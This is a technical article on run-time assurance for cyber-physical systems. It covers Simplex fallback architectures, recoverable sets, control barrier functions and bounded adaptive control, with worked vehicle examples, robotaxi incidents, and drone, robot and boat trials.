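The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with the example of sorting a list, where the result must be correct and should preferably come quickly. Engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to prove correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and a small program that has itself been checked then tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

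A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command, for example, is right. Simplex therefore checks only whether the fallback controller could still bring the system back to safety after the command. If it could, the system carries out the command, even if it is a poor one.

A Simplex system has a main controller, a fallback controller, a monitor that tracks the system's state, and a rule for switching between the controllers. The main controller can be adaptive, learned or human. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a second one based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under its normal controller, the 777 should stay within the range of flight that the second controller can handle.

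The original design protects only against faults in the main controller. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the design's guarantee holds only if the fallback controller and the switching logic run correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the main controller, an operating system crash disables the fallback too.

### Run-time assurance for aircraft

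Aircraft engineers use the broader term run-time assurance for systems that check a controller during operation and override it if necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the main controller was a person. A student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then detected that it was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

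The standards body ASTM turned the approach into a standard, F3269, in 2017. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is meant for functions, such as neural networks, for which developers cannot produce the evidence that aviation authorities normally require. Developers instead produce that evidence for the monitor, the switch and the fallback (called the recovery function in the standard).

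In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the revision, which they worked on. Designers must map the conditions in which the main function is meant to operate. At every point on that map, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must develop one or prohibit operation. The monitor and recovery function must meet the same level of assurance that the main function would otherwise have needed.

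This strict rule would expose many gaps in an ordinary design. But the map, like a table of attributes, covers only the dimensions its designers chose. A map that includes speed and slope but not friction could be complete and still have no fallback that works on ice.

### The recoverable set

A system can still be within all its safety limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away, which has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it. Engineers therefore calculate the recoverable set, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as a set of states within the safety limits from which the fallback controller can keep the system in that same set from then on.

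For a vehicle that brakes in a straight line, the calculation is short. Let d be the free distance ahead, v the speed and a the deceleration that the brakes and the road allow. The margin left after a full stop is

h = d − v²/(2a),

and the recoverable set contains every state in which h is zero or more. While the vehicle brakes, d shrinks at the rate v. The stopping distance v²/(2a) shrinks at the rate v × a/a, which is also v. The margin h therefore stays constant, and a vehicle that starts with a positive margin keeps it until it has stopped.

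When several variables affect one another, engineers often use a Lyapunov function instead. This is a measure V of how far the system is from its target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases while the fallback controller is in charge. Hobbs and colleagues work through an example that also fits a vehicle returning to the centre of its lane. Let x be the vehicle's sideways distance from the centre in metres and w its sideways speed in metres per second. Neither may exceed 1. The fallback steers so that the sideways acceleration is −x − w, and the Lyapunov function is

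V = 1.2x² + 0.2xw + 1.1w².

Because x changes at the rate w, and w at the rate −x − w, V changes at the rate

2.4xw + 0.2w² + 0.2x(−x − w) + 2.2w(−x − w) = −0.2x² − 2w².

This is negative everywhere except at the target, so V can only fall, and a vehicle that starts with V ≤ 1 will keep V ≤ 1. Whenever V ≤ 1, x is at most 0.92 and w at most 0.96, so the vehicle is also within its limits. The states with V ≤ 1 therefore form a recoverable set. A vehicle that is 0.9 metres off centre and moving outwards at 0.9 metres per second is within both limits, but its V is about 2. If the fallback took over in that state, the vehicle would drift out to about 1.15 metres before coming back.

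A set found this way is usually smaller than it could be, which is safe but makes the system switch to the fallback more often than necessary. Designers can reduce this switching by preparing several fallback controllers, each with its own recoverable set, and letting the main controller continue as long as the state is in at least one of these sets.

### Switching early enough

The fallback has to take over while the system is still inside the recoverable set, and it never takes over instantly. The monitor needs time to detect the problem, the computer needs time to switch, and the brakes need time to build up force. If the total delay is τ seconds, the vehicle travels another vτ metres before it starts to brake, so the rule becomes

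d ≥ v²/(2a) + vτ.

At 10 metres per second on snow, the stopping distance grows from 20 metres to 23 if detection takes three sensor readings (0.3 seconds), and to 30 if the monitor averages its readings over a full second. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a general version of this correction for detection delay, which shrinks the recoverable set by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of a time step.

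Another method is to predict where the main controller's command will take the system and switch to the fallback if the prediction lies outside the set. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested how far ahead the system has to predict. Their wheeled robot is intended for tasks such as parcel delivery along pavements, where it must stay within 1 metre of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering commands and measured how far the robot strayed before the fallback brought it back. The table gives the largest deviation for each look-ahead time. The last two columns are for circular paths.

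| Look-ahead | Simulation with the equations behind the recoverable set | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.3 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.5 s | not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

A look-ahead of one control cycle (0.05 seconds) was enough in all 4,000 runs of the simulation that used the same equations as the safety calculation. On the real robot it was far too short, and even 0.5 seconds left a few violations. Only a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds kept the robot within its limit in every configuration. The fallback controllers and calculated sets were the same throughout, so the difference came from things the equations left out.

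Jäger and colleagues chose the 0.75-second margin by trying several values. It allows for one robot's wheel slip and delays on the ground where they tested it, and may be too small on a more slippery surface. They note that their method depends on the range of conditions set at design time, and suggest including slip and actuator delay in the calculation itself.

### When the model behind the set is wrong

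A larger safety margin can absorb a small error in the model, but an unanticipated condition may cause a large error. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system deviates significantly from it.

The proof fails for the delivery vehicle on wet ice. The designers calculated the recoverable set for snow, using a deceleration of 2.45 metres per second squared, but on wet ice the tyres can achieve only 0.78. The free distance still shrinks at the rate v, while the calculated stopping distance shrinks at only 0.32v. The margin h, which should have stayed constant, therefore falls by 0.68 metres for every metre travelled. A falling margin during braking is a clear sign that the model is wrong, but by then the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can.

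The steering fallback has the same problem. Within the calculated set, it may command a sideways acceleration of up to 1.27 metres per second squared, which is well within the grip available on snow but too much for ice. On ice, the proof holds only for states with V up to 0.38. A vehicle with a V of 0.7 can therefore lose its guarantee as soon as it reaches the ice, even if it has moved no further from the centre of the lane.

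One answer is to calculate a safe set that holds for a range of models. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) does this for cases where the main software and the physical machine may fail at the same time. A monitor estimates how far the machine's behaviour deviates from the model, and the system switches to the fallback if the estimate becomes too large or the state is about to leave the safe set. The fallback then uses its own estimate of the deviation to cancel most of it. Wang and colleagues proved a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the ideal one, and shrank the safe set by that amount.

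In 5,000 simulated flights of an aircraft with a sudden physical failure, the monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of cases. The proof does not require the designers to know what has failed, which is an advance for unanticipated conditions. But they must know in advance how large the deviation can be, and the proof assumes that all sensors and actuators work. Cancelling a disturbance also takes force, which the vehicle lacks on ice because braking harder does not create more grip.

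With this approach, designers need a limit on how bad conditions can get, which is often easier to justify than a complete list of conditions. For friction, the only certain lower limit is zero, but no way of braking works without friction, so designers have to choose a higher value and support it with evidence about roads.

### Stopping distances and the choice of speed

The delivery vehicle can improve its chances by driving more slowly, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The table gives its stopping distance, assuming no delay, on snow, wet ice and an even more slippery surface.

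| Speed | Snow (0.25) | Wet ice (0.08) | Friction of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 64 m | 255 m |
| 5.7 m/s | 6.5 m | 20 m | 82 m |
| 2.8 m/s | 1.6 m | 5 m | 20 m |

If the vehicle always keeps 20 metres of free road ahead, it has just enough room to stop from full speed on snow, but on wet ice it can stop in time only from speeds below about 5.7 metres per second. From 10 metres per second on the ice, it would hit an obstacle at the end of that distance at about 8 metres per second, even with its brakes fully applied. Allowing one second for detection lowers the safe speed on ice to 4.9 metres per second. On the surface with a friction coefficient of 0.02, the vehicle would have to drive at a slow jogging pace even with no detection delay.

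The vehicle must slow down before it reaches the ice. Once it is on the ice, braking from 10 to 5.7 metres per second takes 43 metres and stopping from there takes another 20, which adds up to the same 64 metres as a single stop. The vehicle therefore needs an earlier warning, such as a temperature near freezing after rain or a report from another vehicle. If it slows at every such warning, it will often slow when there is no ice, and at 5.7 metres per second the affected part of the trip takes 1.8 times as long.

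### What each kind of fallback assumes

The main fallbacks include stopping, slowing down, switching to a simpler controller that keeps the system going, and handing over to a person. Each depends on something that an unanticipated condition may have changed.

| Fallback | What it assumes | Problem on wet ice |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | There is enough grip and room to stop, and the place is safe to stand in | The stop takes 64 m, and the vehicle slides on slopes steeper than 8% |
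| Slow down | There is time to slow, and slow travel is safe there | Slowing to 5.7 m/s takes 43 m |
| Use a simple controller | Its model still holds, and its sensors and actuators work | It may ask for more force than the tyres can pass to the road |
| Hand over to a person | The person is available, understands the situation and has time to act | An obstacle 30 m ahead is three seconds away |

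For a ground vehicle, slowing down is usually the fallback that assumes the least about the operating condition. A slower vehicle has less kinetic energy to lose on any surface, and the monitor has more time to identify the condition. But on a fast road, a vehicle moving at walking pace is an obstacle to other traffic.

Confidence in a simple controller depends on its service history as much as on proofs. The control laws in the 777's second controller had been exposed to 25 years of weather, faults and pilots on another aircraft, probably including conditions that nobody had listed. That record is evidence about airline flights but weak evidence about other uses. A simple controller may also share sensors with the main one, so a sensor fault could give both of them wrong data.

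A person may recognise a burst water main or a police officer's hand signal that no designer programmed the software to recognise. The ASTM standard therefore allows a human to serve as the recovery function. But the person must know that help is needed and be able to give it. The F-16 student was unconscious, and the pilot of the X-15-3 probably misread an instrument and left the adaptive controller engaged.

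Designers can combine these options. The delivery vehicle could slow when it first detects something unfamiliar, stop if the road ahead is clear for long enough, and call a person once it has stopped somewhere safe. The ASTM standard allows several recovery functions, provided the monitor selects one unambiguously. Nagarajan and colleagues say that how to choose between conflicting monitors and recovery functions needs more research.

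### Systems that have no safe place to stop

An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks that keep the system moving along a path it can safely repeat, such as a circle for an aeroplane. A spacecraft near another one can enter an elliptical path around it that needs no thrust and never comes too close. It can stay on this path for a long time if the model of its orbit is right, but an aeroplane uses fuel on every circle. Circling gives the aeroplane's operators time to find a solution, but they must stop circling while the aeroplane can still reach a runway.

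Sometimes the fallback is a controlled loss of the machine. The German Aerospace Center studied a cargo drone, ALAADy, that would fly over thinly populated land. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a monitor that ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over a town. Ending the flight is safe only if the area below is empty.

An automated car can stop much more safely in some places than in others. The standard SAE J3016 uses the term minimal risk condition for the stable state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip, such as a stop at the roadside. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that this concept needs to include a minimum level of safety for the final state. Otherwise, a company could count a halt in the middle of a junction as a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that a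 car which simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, where the system still depends on a person to take over, rather than level 4, where it does not.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Pulling over to the roadside can itself be dangerous. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise said in its recall filing that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was.

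Pulling over is a sensible response to most minor collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But it relies on the car having correctly identified what it hit, and on the space under and around the car being clear. The software had misidentified what it hit and had no evidence that the space was clear. A rule that the car must stay still after any collision until it has located the other party would have prevented the dragging, but it would also lead to more blocked lanes.

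Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, operated about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. The mayor said that some had blocked emergency vehicles and that he had called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

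Waymo's designers had anticipated dark traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo published three days after the outage, explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such signals that Saturday. But a car may also ask a person to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for an answer in streets that were already congested.

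Waymo's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The company did not publish the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of staff, so readers cannot compare the 7,000 successful crossings with the number of failures. Before Waymo gave its account, outside experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile phone connection between the cars and the staff. Smith also suggested that the cars might have received advice and rejected it. Either problem could have occurred alongside a backlog.

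### How a queue can stop half a fleet

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a fleet can jam although each car rarely needs help. Suppose that 1,000 cars are driving during a blackout, each asks for confirmation once in every 25 minutes of driving, and the staff can clear 20 requests a minute. At first the cars send 1,000/25 = 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the staff can handle. The queue grows, but a waiting car sends no new requests. The system therefore settles when the cars still moving send only as many requests as the staff can answer:

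moving cars / 25 = 20, so moving cars = 500.

The other 500 cars are stopped. The staff answer 20 cars a minute, so each car waits about 25 minutes for its turn. The jam forms quickly, with about 316 cars stopped after 25 minutes and 455 after an hour.

On an ordinary day, the same cars might each send one request every 250 minutes. That would be four requests a minute in total, leaving the staff idle most of the time. Months of such records would not reveal the problem, because requests from different cars would be nearly independent, whereas the blackout made them arrive together.

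By the same calculation, each additional request that the staff can clear per minute puts another 25 cars back in motion, so the company would have to double its capacity to keep the whole fleet moving. If the cars asked only once an hour, they would send about 17 requests a minute and the existing staff could keep up. Waymo chose to reduce requests by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for first responders.

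Real queues can be worse than this one. Smith has seen companies manage such requests poorly, which can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may help a car that still can't move because another is in its way, and that car may need help again later.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to the handling of traffic lights and added, "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," in an article that Insurance Journal carried. He argued that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake and to get further permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. He also wanted Waymo to hold mock disaster drills with city officials. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the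 US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations and disputed that the blackout was a rare case, since California often loses power.

Koopman's criticism is persuasive because Waymo's main technical fix is specific to power cuts. An earthquake could also block roads, damage the mobile network and keep the remote staff from working, and information about the power supply would not solve any of these problems. As a more general fallback, a car that gets no answer within a minute or two could leave the junction and park without help, much as Waymo eventually instructed its fleet to do. Several hundred cars would still need kerb space, in streets that other drivers were trying to leave at the same time.

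## Adapting within limits fixed in advance

A climbing rocket or a ship refueling from another ship alongside cannot stop when conditions change, so its controller has to adapt. Adaptation is safest when the designers know roughly what kind of change to expect, such as a weaker thruster, more wind or a heavier load, even if they don't know how large it will be or when it will come. They can then limit in advance what the adaptation may do, and sometimes prove that the system stays safe within those limits.

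### Projection

Projection would have stopped the parameter drift in the Rohrs counterexample at a set limit. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, analysed a controller with one adjustable parameter, θ, which multiplies the measured output x to form part of the command. The ordinary adaptation law changes θ at the rate

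y = −γ·x·e,

where e is the error relative to the reference model and γ sets the speed of adaptation. Projection adds an inner limit θ₁ and an outer limit θ₂ on the size of θ. Inside the inner limit, the law stays the same. When θ is between the two limits and moving outwards, the law becomes

dθ/dt = y × (θ₂² − θ²)/(θ₂² − θ₁²).

The added factor falls from one at the inner limit to zero at the outer limit. With limits of 8 and 10, for example, outward adaptation runs at 53% of its normal speed when the parameter θ is 9 and stops when θ is 10. The factor never slows movement back towards zero. The parameter therefore stays within the outer limit, however the machine behaves.

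A bounded parameter does not guarantee a bounded error, because the loop could be unstable at a value inside the limits. Hussain and colleagues proved that the error also stays bounded under three conditions. First, the loop must be stable when θ is frozen at the edge of its range, −θ₂, where the corrective feedback is strongest. This must hold with the unmodelled dynamics included, for every value of the machine's own coefficient that the designers allow for. Second, the inner limit must be wide enough to contain the right θ for each of those values. Third, the thickness of a layer next to the outer limit is restricted. The error then stays bounded for any bounded reference signal, including uninformative ones.

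The dynamics that Rohrs and colleagues left out of their model pass this test for suitable limits. In their example, the right value of k_y is −1 and the loop becomes unstable at about −17. If the designers know only that the machine's coefficient (actually −1) lies between −1 and 1, the conditions allow an outer limit for k_y between −2 and about −13. The limit cannot extend to −17 because some other machines with coefficients in the designers' range become unstable sooner. With a limit of −5, the slow drift would stop there and the loop would remain stable.

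The proof covers a machine whose modelled part is first-order, and does not show that the error will be small enough for safety. It also requires the designers to know enough about the dynamics they left out of the model to be sure that the loop passes the test. With a tighter limit, the loop can tolerate more unmodelled dynamics, but the controller can compensate for a smaller range of changes.

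### L1 adaptive control and its low-pass filter

Fast adaptation helps after a sudden change, but also makes a controller react to sensor noise and to oscillations the model leaves out. L1 adaptive control separates the speed of estimation from the speed of correction. Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts in *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*.

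The first part is a predictor, a model of the machine that runs alongside it. Suppose the delivery vehicle meets a headwind that slows it by 0.5 metres per second every second. After 0.01 seconds, the predicted speed is 0.005 metres per second higher than the measured speed. An adaptive law then finds the disturbance that would explain the difference. For short time steps it is roughly

estimated disturbance = −(predicted speed − measured speed) / (length of the time step),

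which gives −0.5 after a single step. However, a sensor error of only 0.01 metres per second would change this estimate by 1 metre per second squared, twice the effect of the wind.

The third part, a low-pass filter, therefore smooths the estimate before the controller acts on it, passing slow changes and weakening fast ones. If its bandwidth is 2 radians per second, a sensor error that lasts for one time step changes the command by only about 0.02 metres per second squared. At 16.1 radians per second, where the machine in the Rohrs example lagged by half a cycle, the filter passes about an eighth of the signal. The filter also delays the controller's response, so the controller cancels 63% of the wind's effect after half a second and 95% after one and a half seconds.

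For a broad class of systems, engineers can calculate in advance how far the machine may deviate from its intended path, including just after a change. They must choose a bandwidth that satisfies a stability condition, and the controller can cancel only disturbances that act in the same way as its own commands. It can cancel a headwind, because the motor can push against it, but not a sideways push on a vehicle that can only drive forwards and turn. Pathak and colleagues list earlier uses of the method on a 5.5% scale model of an aircraft at NASA, on a Learjet and on drones.

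### Adaptation with limited authority

Designers can also keep a fixed main controller and let the adaptive part change that controller's commands only by a limited amount. NASA took this approach for its heavy rocket, the Space Launch System. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the rocket's adaptive controller borrows concepts from the X-15.

Suppose engineers have tested a fixed controller and found it stable with a gain between 0.4 and 2.5 times the normal value. If the adaptive part can only multiply the gain by between 0.5 and 2, and changes it slowly, a wrong adaptation makes the control worse but does not destabilise it. On the delivery vehicle, a multiplier of up to 2 would fully compensate for brakes that had lost half their effect, but not for brakes that had lost three-quarters. A multiplier that stays at 2 also reveals a fault that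 unlimited adaptation might have hidden.

The tested range applies only to the machine as tested. An unanticipated condition, such as an added delay in the control loop, can narrow the safe range, and a multiplier of 2 may then be too high. Successful launches are weak evidence about this risk, because the adaptive part of a rocket's controller should have almost nothing to correct when the rocket behaves as predicted.

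### Control barrier functions

Limits on parameters and gains keep a control loop stable, but a stable vehicle can still hit an obstacle. A safety filter checks each command against the safety requirement itself and changes the command only as much as needed to meet it. The main controller stays in use, whereas Simplex switches to a fallback controller.

Most such filters use a control barrier function, h, which is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. At every time step, the command must satisfy

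h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(present state),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. A system that starts with a positive h then keeps h at zero or above, because h may shrink by no more than the fraction α in each step. If the main controller's command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it.

For the delivery vehicle, h can be the margin left after a full stop. Suppose α is 0.1 and each time step is 0.1 seconds. At 10 metres per second on snow, with an obstacle 30 metres ahead, the margin is 9.6 metres, so the vehicle may lose at most 0.96 metres of it in the next step. Holding its speed would use up 1 metre, so the filter applies 4% of full braking. At the same speed, it would apply half of full braking with a margin of 5 metres, and full braking with no margin.

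A wrong model breaks this guarantee because the filter uses the model to predict the next state. On wet ice, the vehicle needs 64 metres to stop, but the filter's calculations satisfy the condition until only 30 metres remain. The filter then begins braking gently, 34 metres too late.

One remedy is to make the condition stricter by adding a margin ε to its right-hand side, as Xiao, He and colleagues (2023) do in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*. Their proof holds if ε is larger than the combined effect of errors in the model of how the machine moves by itself, the model of how it responds to commands, and the estimate of its surroundings. In their tests, a model car reached its goal without a collision while pulling a box or chairs, though its training had included neither. But designers have to know the largest possible errors beforehand, and the driving data from which they can estimate them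 cover only conditions in which somebody has already driven.

### LBA-CBF

A margin large enough for every condition makes a machine very cautious. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, published in October 2026, instead use recent data to decide which models the filter has to respect. Their method keeps a bank of models, each with different values for quantities such as wind or payload. At every time step, each model predicts the step that has just ended, and its score is the sum of its squared prediction errors over the last few steps. The filter keeps every model that satisfies

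score ≤ lowest score + tolerance,

and picks the command nearest to the main controller's that meets the barrier condition for all of them. A tolerance of zero normally leaves only the best-fitting model, and a very large one keeps the whole bank. Because old data drop out of the score after a few steps, the filter can respond quickly to a sudden change, and nobody has to specify how or when conditions switch.

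AL-Sunni and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a small drone that had to descend through five gates between obstacles. A sideways wind reversed three times without warning, and an unknown payload raised the drone's mass by 30%. The bank contained 11,341 models, and scores covered the last 0.1 seconds. They tested each filter from the same 26 random starting points.

| Filter | No collision | Reached the goal | Both |
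|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true conditions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust adaptive filter | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| L1 adaptive filter | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Filter with a disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Fixed worst-case filter | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed normal model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The worst-case filter avoided collisions only because the drone climbed out of the test area within 0.35 seconds and never came back. With LBA-CBF, a larger tolerance made the drone stay further from obstacles. Over a wider set of courses, the median closest approach rose from 16.7 centimetres at zero tolerance to 26.7 centimetres at the largest tolerance tested.

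The three adaptive competitors were at a disadvantage because they treated every change as an extra force. A heavier drone also responds less to its rotors, and only the LBA-CBF bank included payload as a variable, a difference AL-Sunni and colleagues acknowledge. In another of their tests, a bank of five models without payload had persistently high prediction errors. A bank of 25 that included payload did much better, but adding further variables helped little, so choosing the right variable mattered more than having thousands of models.

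On real machines, the method did better than the same controllers with a fixed model. With a fan pushing it towards an obstacle, a palm-sized drone never entered the forbidden zone in eight flights with LBA-CBF, but did so in six of eight with the fixed model. It also stayed safe with a weight swinging below it on a rope, and after the researchers cut the rope in flight. With LBA-CBF, a model race car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones, but it crashed both times with the fixed model. The runs were few, but the controllers in each comparison differed only in whether the model adapted.

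### When no model in the bank fits

The safety proof for LBA-CBF requires the bank to contain a model whose barrier prediction is at least as pessimistic as reality for every possible command, and the filter must keep that model. The true conditions do not have to be in the bank, which is an advantage over methods that need the true mode on their list. For example, a model of a very slippery road can protect a vehicle on any less slippery one.

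If the delivery vehicle's bank contains only models for dry road, wet road and snow, the proof does not cover wet ice. All three models predict more grip than the ice provides, so the vehicle is unprotected even if the filter keeps all of them. The lowest friction coefficient in the race car's bank was 0.1, just above the ice's 0.08. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second that relied on a coefficient of 0.1 would allow 51 metres to stop on the ice but need 64.

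Adding a model with a coefficient of 0.02 helps only if the filter keeps it. Suppose the vehicle drives onto slush with a coefficient of 0.15. If the score is the sum of squared friction errors over five noise-free readings, the snow model scores 0.05 and the slippery model 0.085. With a tolerance of zero, the filter keeps only the snow model, and the vehicle allows 20 metres for a stop that takes 34. A tolerance of 0.035 would keep the slippery model too. But keeping it on a surface with a coefficient of 0.24 would require a tolerance of about 0.24, and with that tolerance the vehicle would drive on ordinary packed snow almost as slowly as the slippery model requires.

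A denser bank largely solves this problem. With a model at every 0.01, a slightly pessimistic model is always close to the truth and fits the data almost as well as the best model. Computers can now run large banks. AL-Sunni and colleagues updated the scores of all 11,341 models in about a millisecond on a laptop processor. But even a dense bank covers only the variables its designers included, within the limits they chose.

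The right tolerance depends on the true conditions, which the controller does not know, so AL-Sunni and colleagues chose it by trial. The only tolerance certain to be large enough keeps every model in the bank. All the tests on real machines used a tolerance of zero, where the proof applies only if the best-fitting model also happens to be pessimistic enough. The good results in those tests are therefore experimental evidence for the method, and the proof does little to explain them.

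The proof also assumes that some command satisfies all the conditions at once. When no command did in the simulation, the software applied the main controller's original command, which ignored obstacles. Every collision of the three adaptive competitors followed a failure to find a command that met all the conditions. For a real vehicle, braking or another fallback would usually be better.

Like other banks that only compare models with each other, LBA-CBF needs an absolute test of fit. For example, the system could switch to a fallback when even the lowest score exceeds a set limit. The published experiments do not test any condition outside the bank's range.

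### DARPA's trials with a tracked vehicle

The US military research agency DARPA has funded work on this problem through its Learning Introspective Control programme. According to DARPA's *LINC*, the programme aims to let vehicles, ships and robots respond to "events not predicted at design time". The technology is meant to continually compare a machine's behaviour with a learned model, determine whether any difference threatens stability, update the control law and inform the operator.

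A Caltech team took part in trials at Sandia National Laboratories in 2023 with a small tracked robot, which a human driver steered through the course with a joystick. *MAGICVFM* (Lupu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the course, which had a winding path between walls, a slippery wooden ramp with patches of carpet, a narrowing corridor and a series of wooden wedges. On the winding path, the organisers' software slowed the robot's tracks by varying amounts without notifying the driver or the controller.

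The controller had four adjustable parameters, one for each entry in a table that relates the commanded forward speed and turn rate to the robot's motion. A slower track changes exactly these entries. The designers had therefore built the form of the fault into the controller, and only its timing and size were new. Slipping on carpet or wood is less regular, but the same four parameters can represent much of its effect.

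With the adaptive system on, the error in forward speed on the winding track fell by 42% and the error in turn rate by 19%. These figures probably overstate the benefit of adaptation, because the robot also drove about 2.5 times more slowly, which makes accurate control easier. Lupu and colleagues also measured the error without the system against the driver's joystick commands, but the error with it against a path that planning software had already adjusted to the robot's abilities.

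An indoor test by the same team is fairer because the robot followed the same figure-of-eight path every time. Software repeatedly cut the speed of the right track by 70%. The average position error was 10.2 centimetres with a fixed controller and 7.9 with the four-parameter adaptive one, a reduction of 23%. A third controller, which also used camera images of the ground, reduced the error by 31%.

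Foresight helped more on two outdoor slopes of stone and gravel, where the version with camera images had a position error of 6.1 centimetres, against 13.0 for the four-parameter version. But the team had trained the camera version on 20 minutes of driving on those same slopes.

### The boat trials

Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on uncrewed boats. Aurora Flight Sciences (2024) describes their first field tests as part of a preliminary project for the DARPA programme. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (Mahesh, Paine and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from the last day of testing, in November 2023 on the Charles River near MIT.

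Their controller combines several of the limits described above. A fixed controller steers the boat, and an adaptive part adds corrections. Projection bounds the adaptive parameters, and a dead zone stops them from changing when the error is small. The researchers chose disturbances larger than they would reasonably expect in operation. Software halved the left thruster's power, a sail opened to catch the wind, or a five-gallon bucket fell into the water and dragged behind the boat. They compared the adaptive controller with the fixed controller alone and with an older one the boat had used for about seven years.

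| Disturbance | Older controller | New fixed controller | Fixed controller with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural wind and waves only | 0.94 m | 0.47 m | 0.45 m |
| Left thruster at half power | 2.54 m | 0.45 m | 0.49 m |
| Trailing bucket | 1.89 m | 0.57 m | 0.43 m |
| Open sail | 1.07 m | 0.65 m | 0.59 m |

With adaptation, the average position error was 45% to 81% lower than with the older controller, but most of that improvement came from the better fixed controller. Adaptation itself clearly helped with the bucket, made little difference with natural disturbances or the sail, and slightly increased the error with the weak thruster.

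In the first of two harder tests, a boat had to stay alongside another, as in refuelling at sea. In the second, it had to pass through a virtual canal 8 metres wide. The adaptive controller succeeded in both tests and the older one failed both. Mahesh and colleagues did not run the new fixed controller in these tests, so the results do not show whether adaptation was necessary.

When two large ships sail close together, the water flowing between them can pull them sideways towards each other. The test boats were too small to produce this effect, so the researchers simulated it by changing the thruster commands to make the boats turn. The simulated disturbance therefore acted through the thrusters, as the adaptive controller assumes disturbances do. A real sideways pull would have been harder to handle because the boat has no sideways thruster, and Mahesh and colleagues state that their simplified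 model leaves out sideways disturbances.

In late 2025, the team ran a larger demonstration in which a boat 1.5 metres long had to hold its position beside one of 5 metres. The hazards were wind loading, thruster failure and a simulated pull between the hulls. Aurora Flight Sciences reports that an unaided human operator kept the boat in the safe zone 63% of the time. This rose to 82% when the adaptive system assisted the operator, and to 94% when the operator only set targets such as speed and position and the system steered. The system also shortened average recovery time by 34% when assisting, according to the trade website Unmanned Systems Technology, and by 61% when steering.

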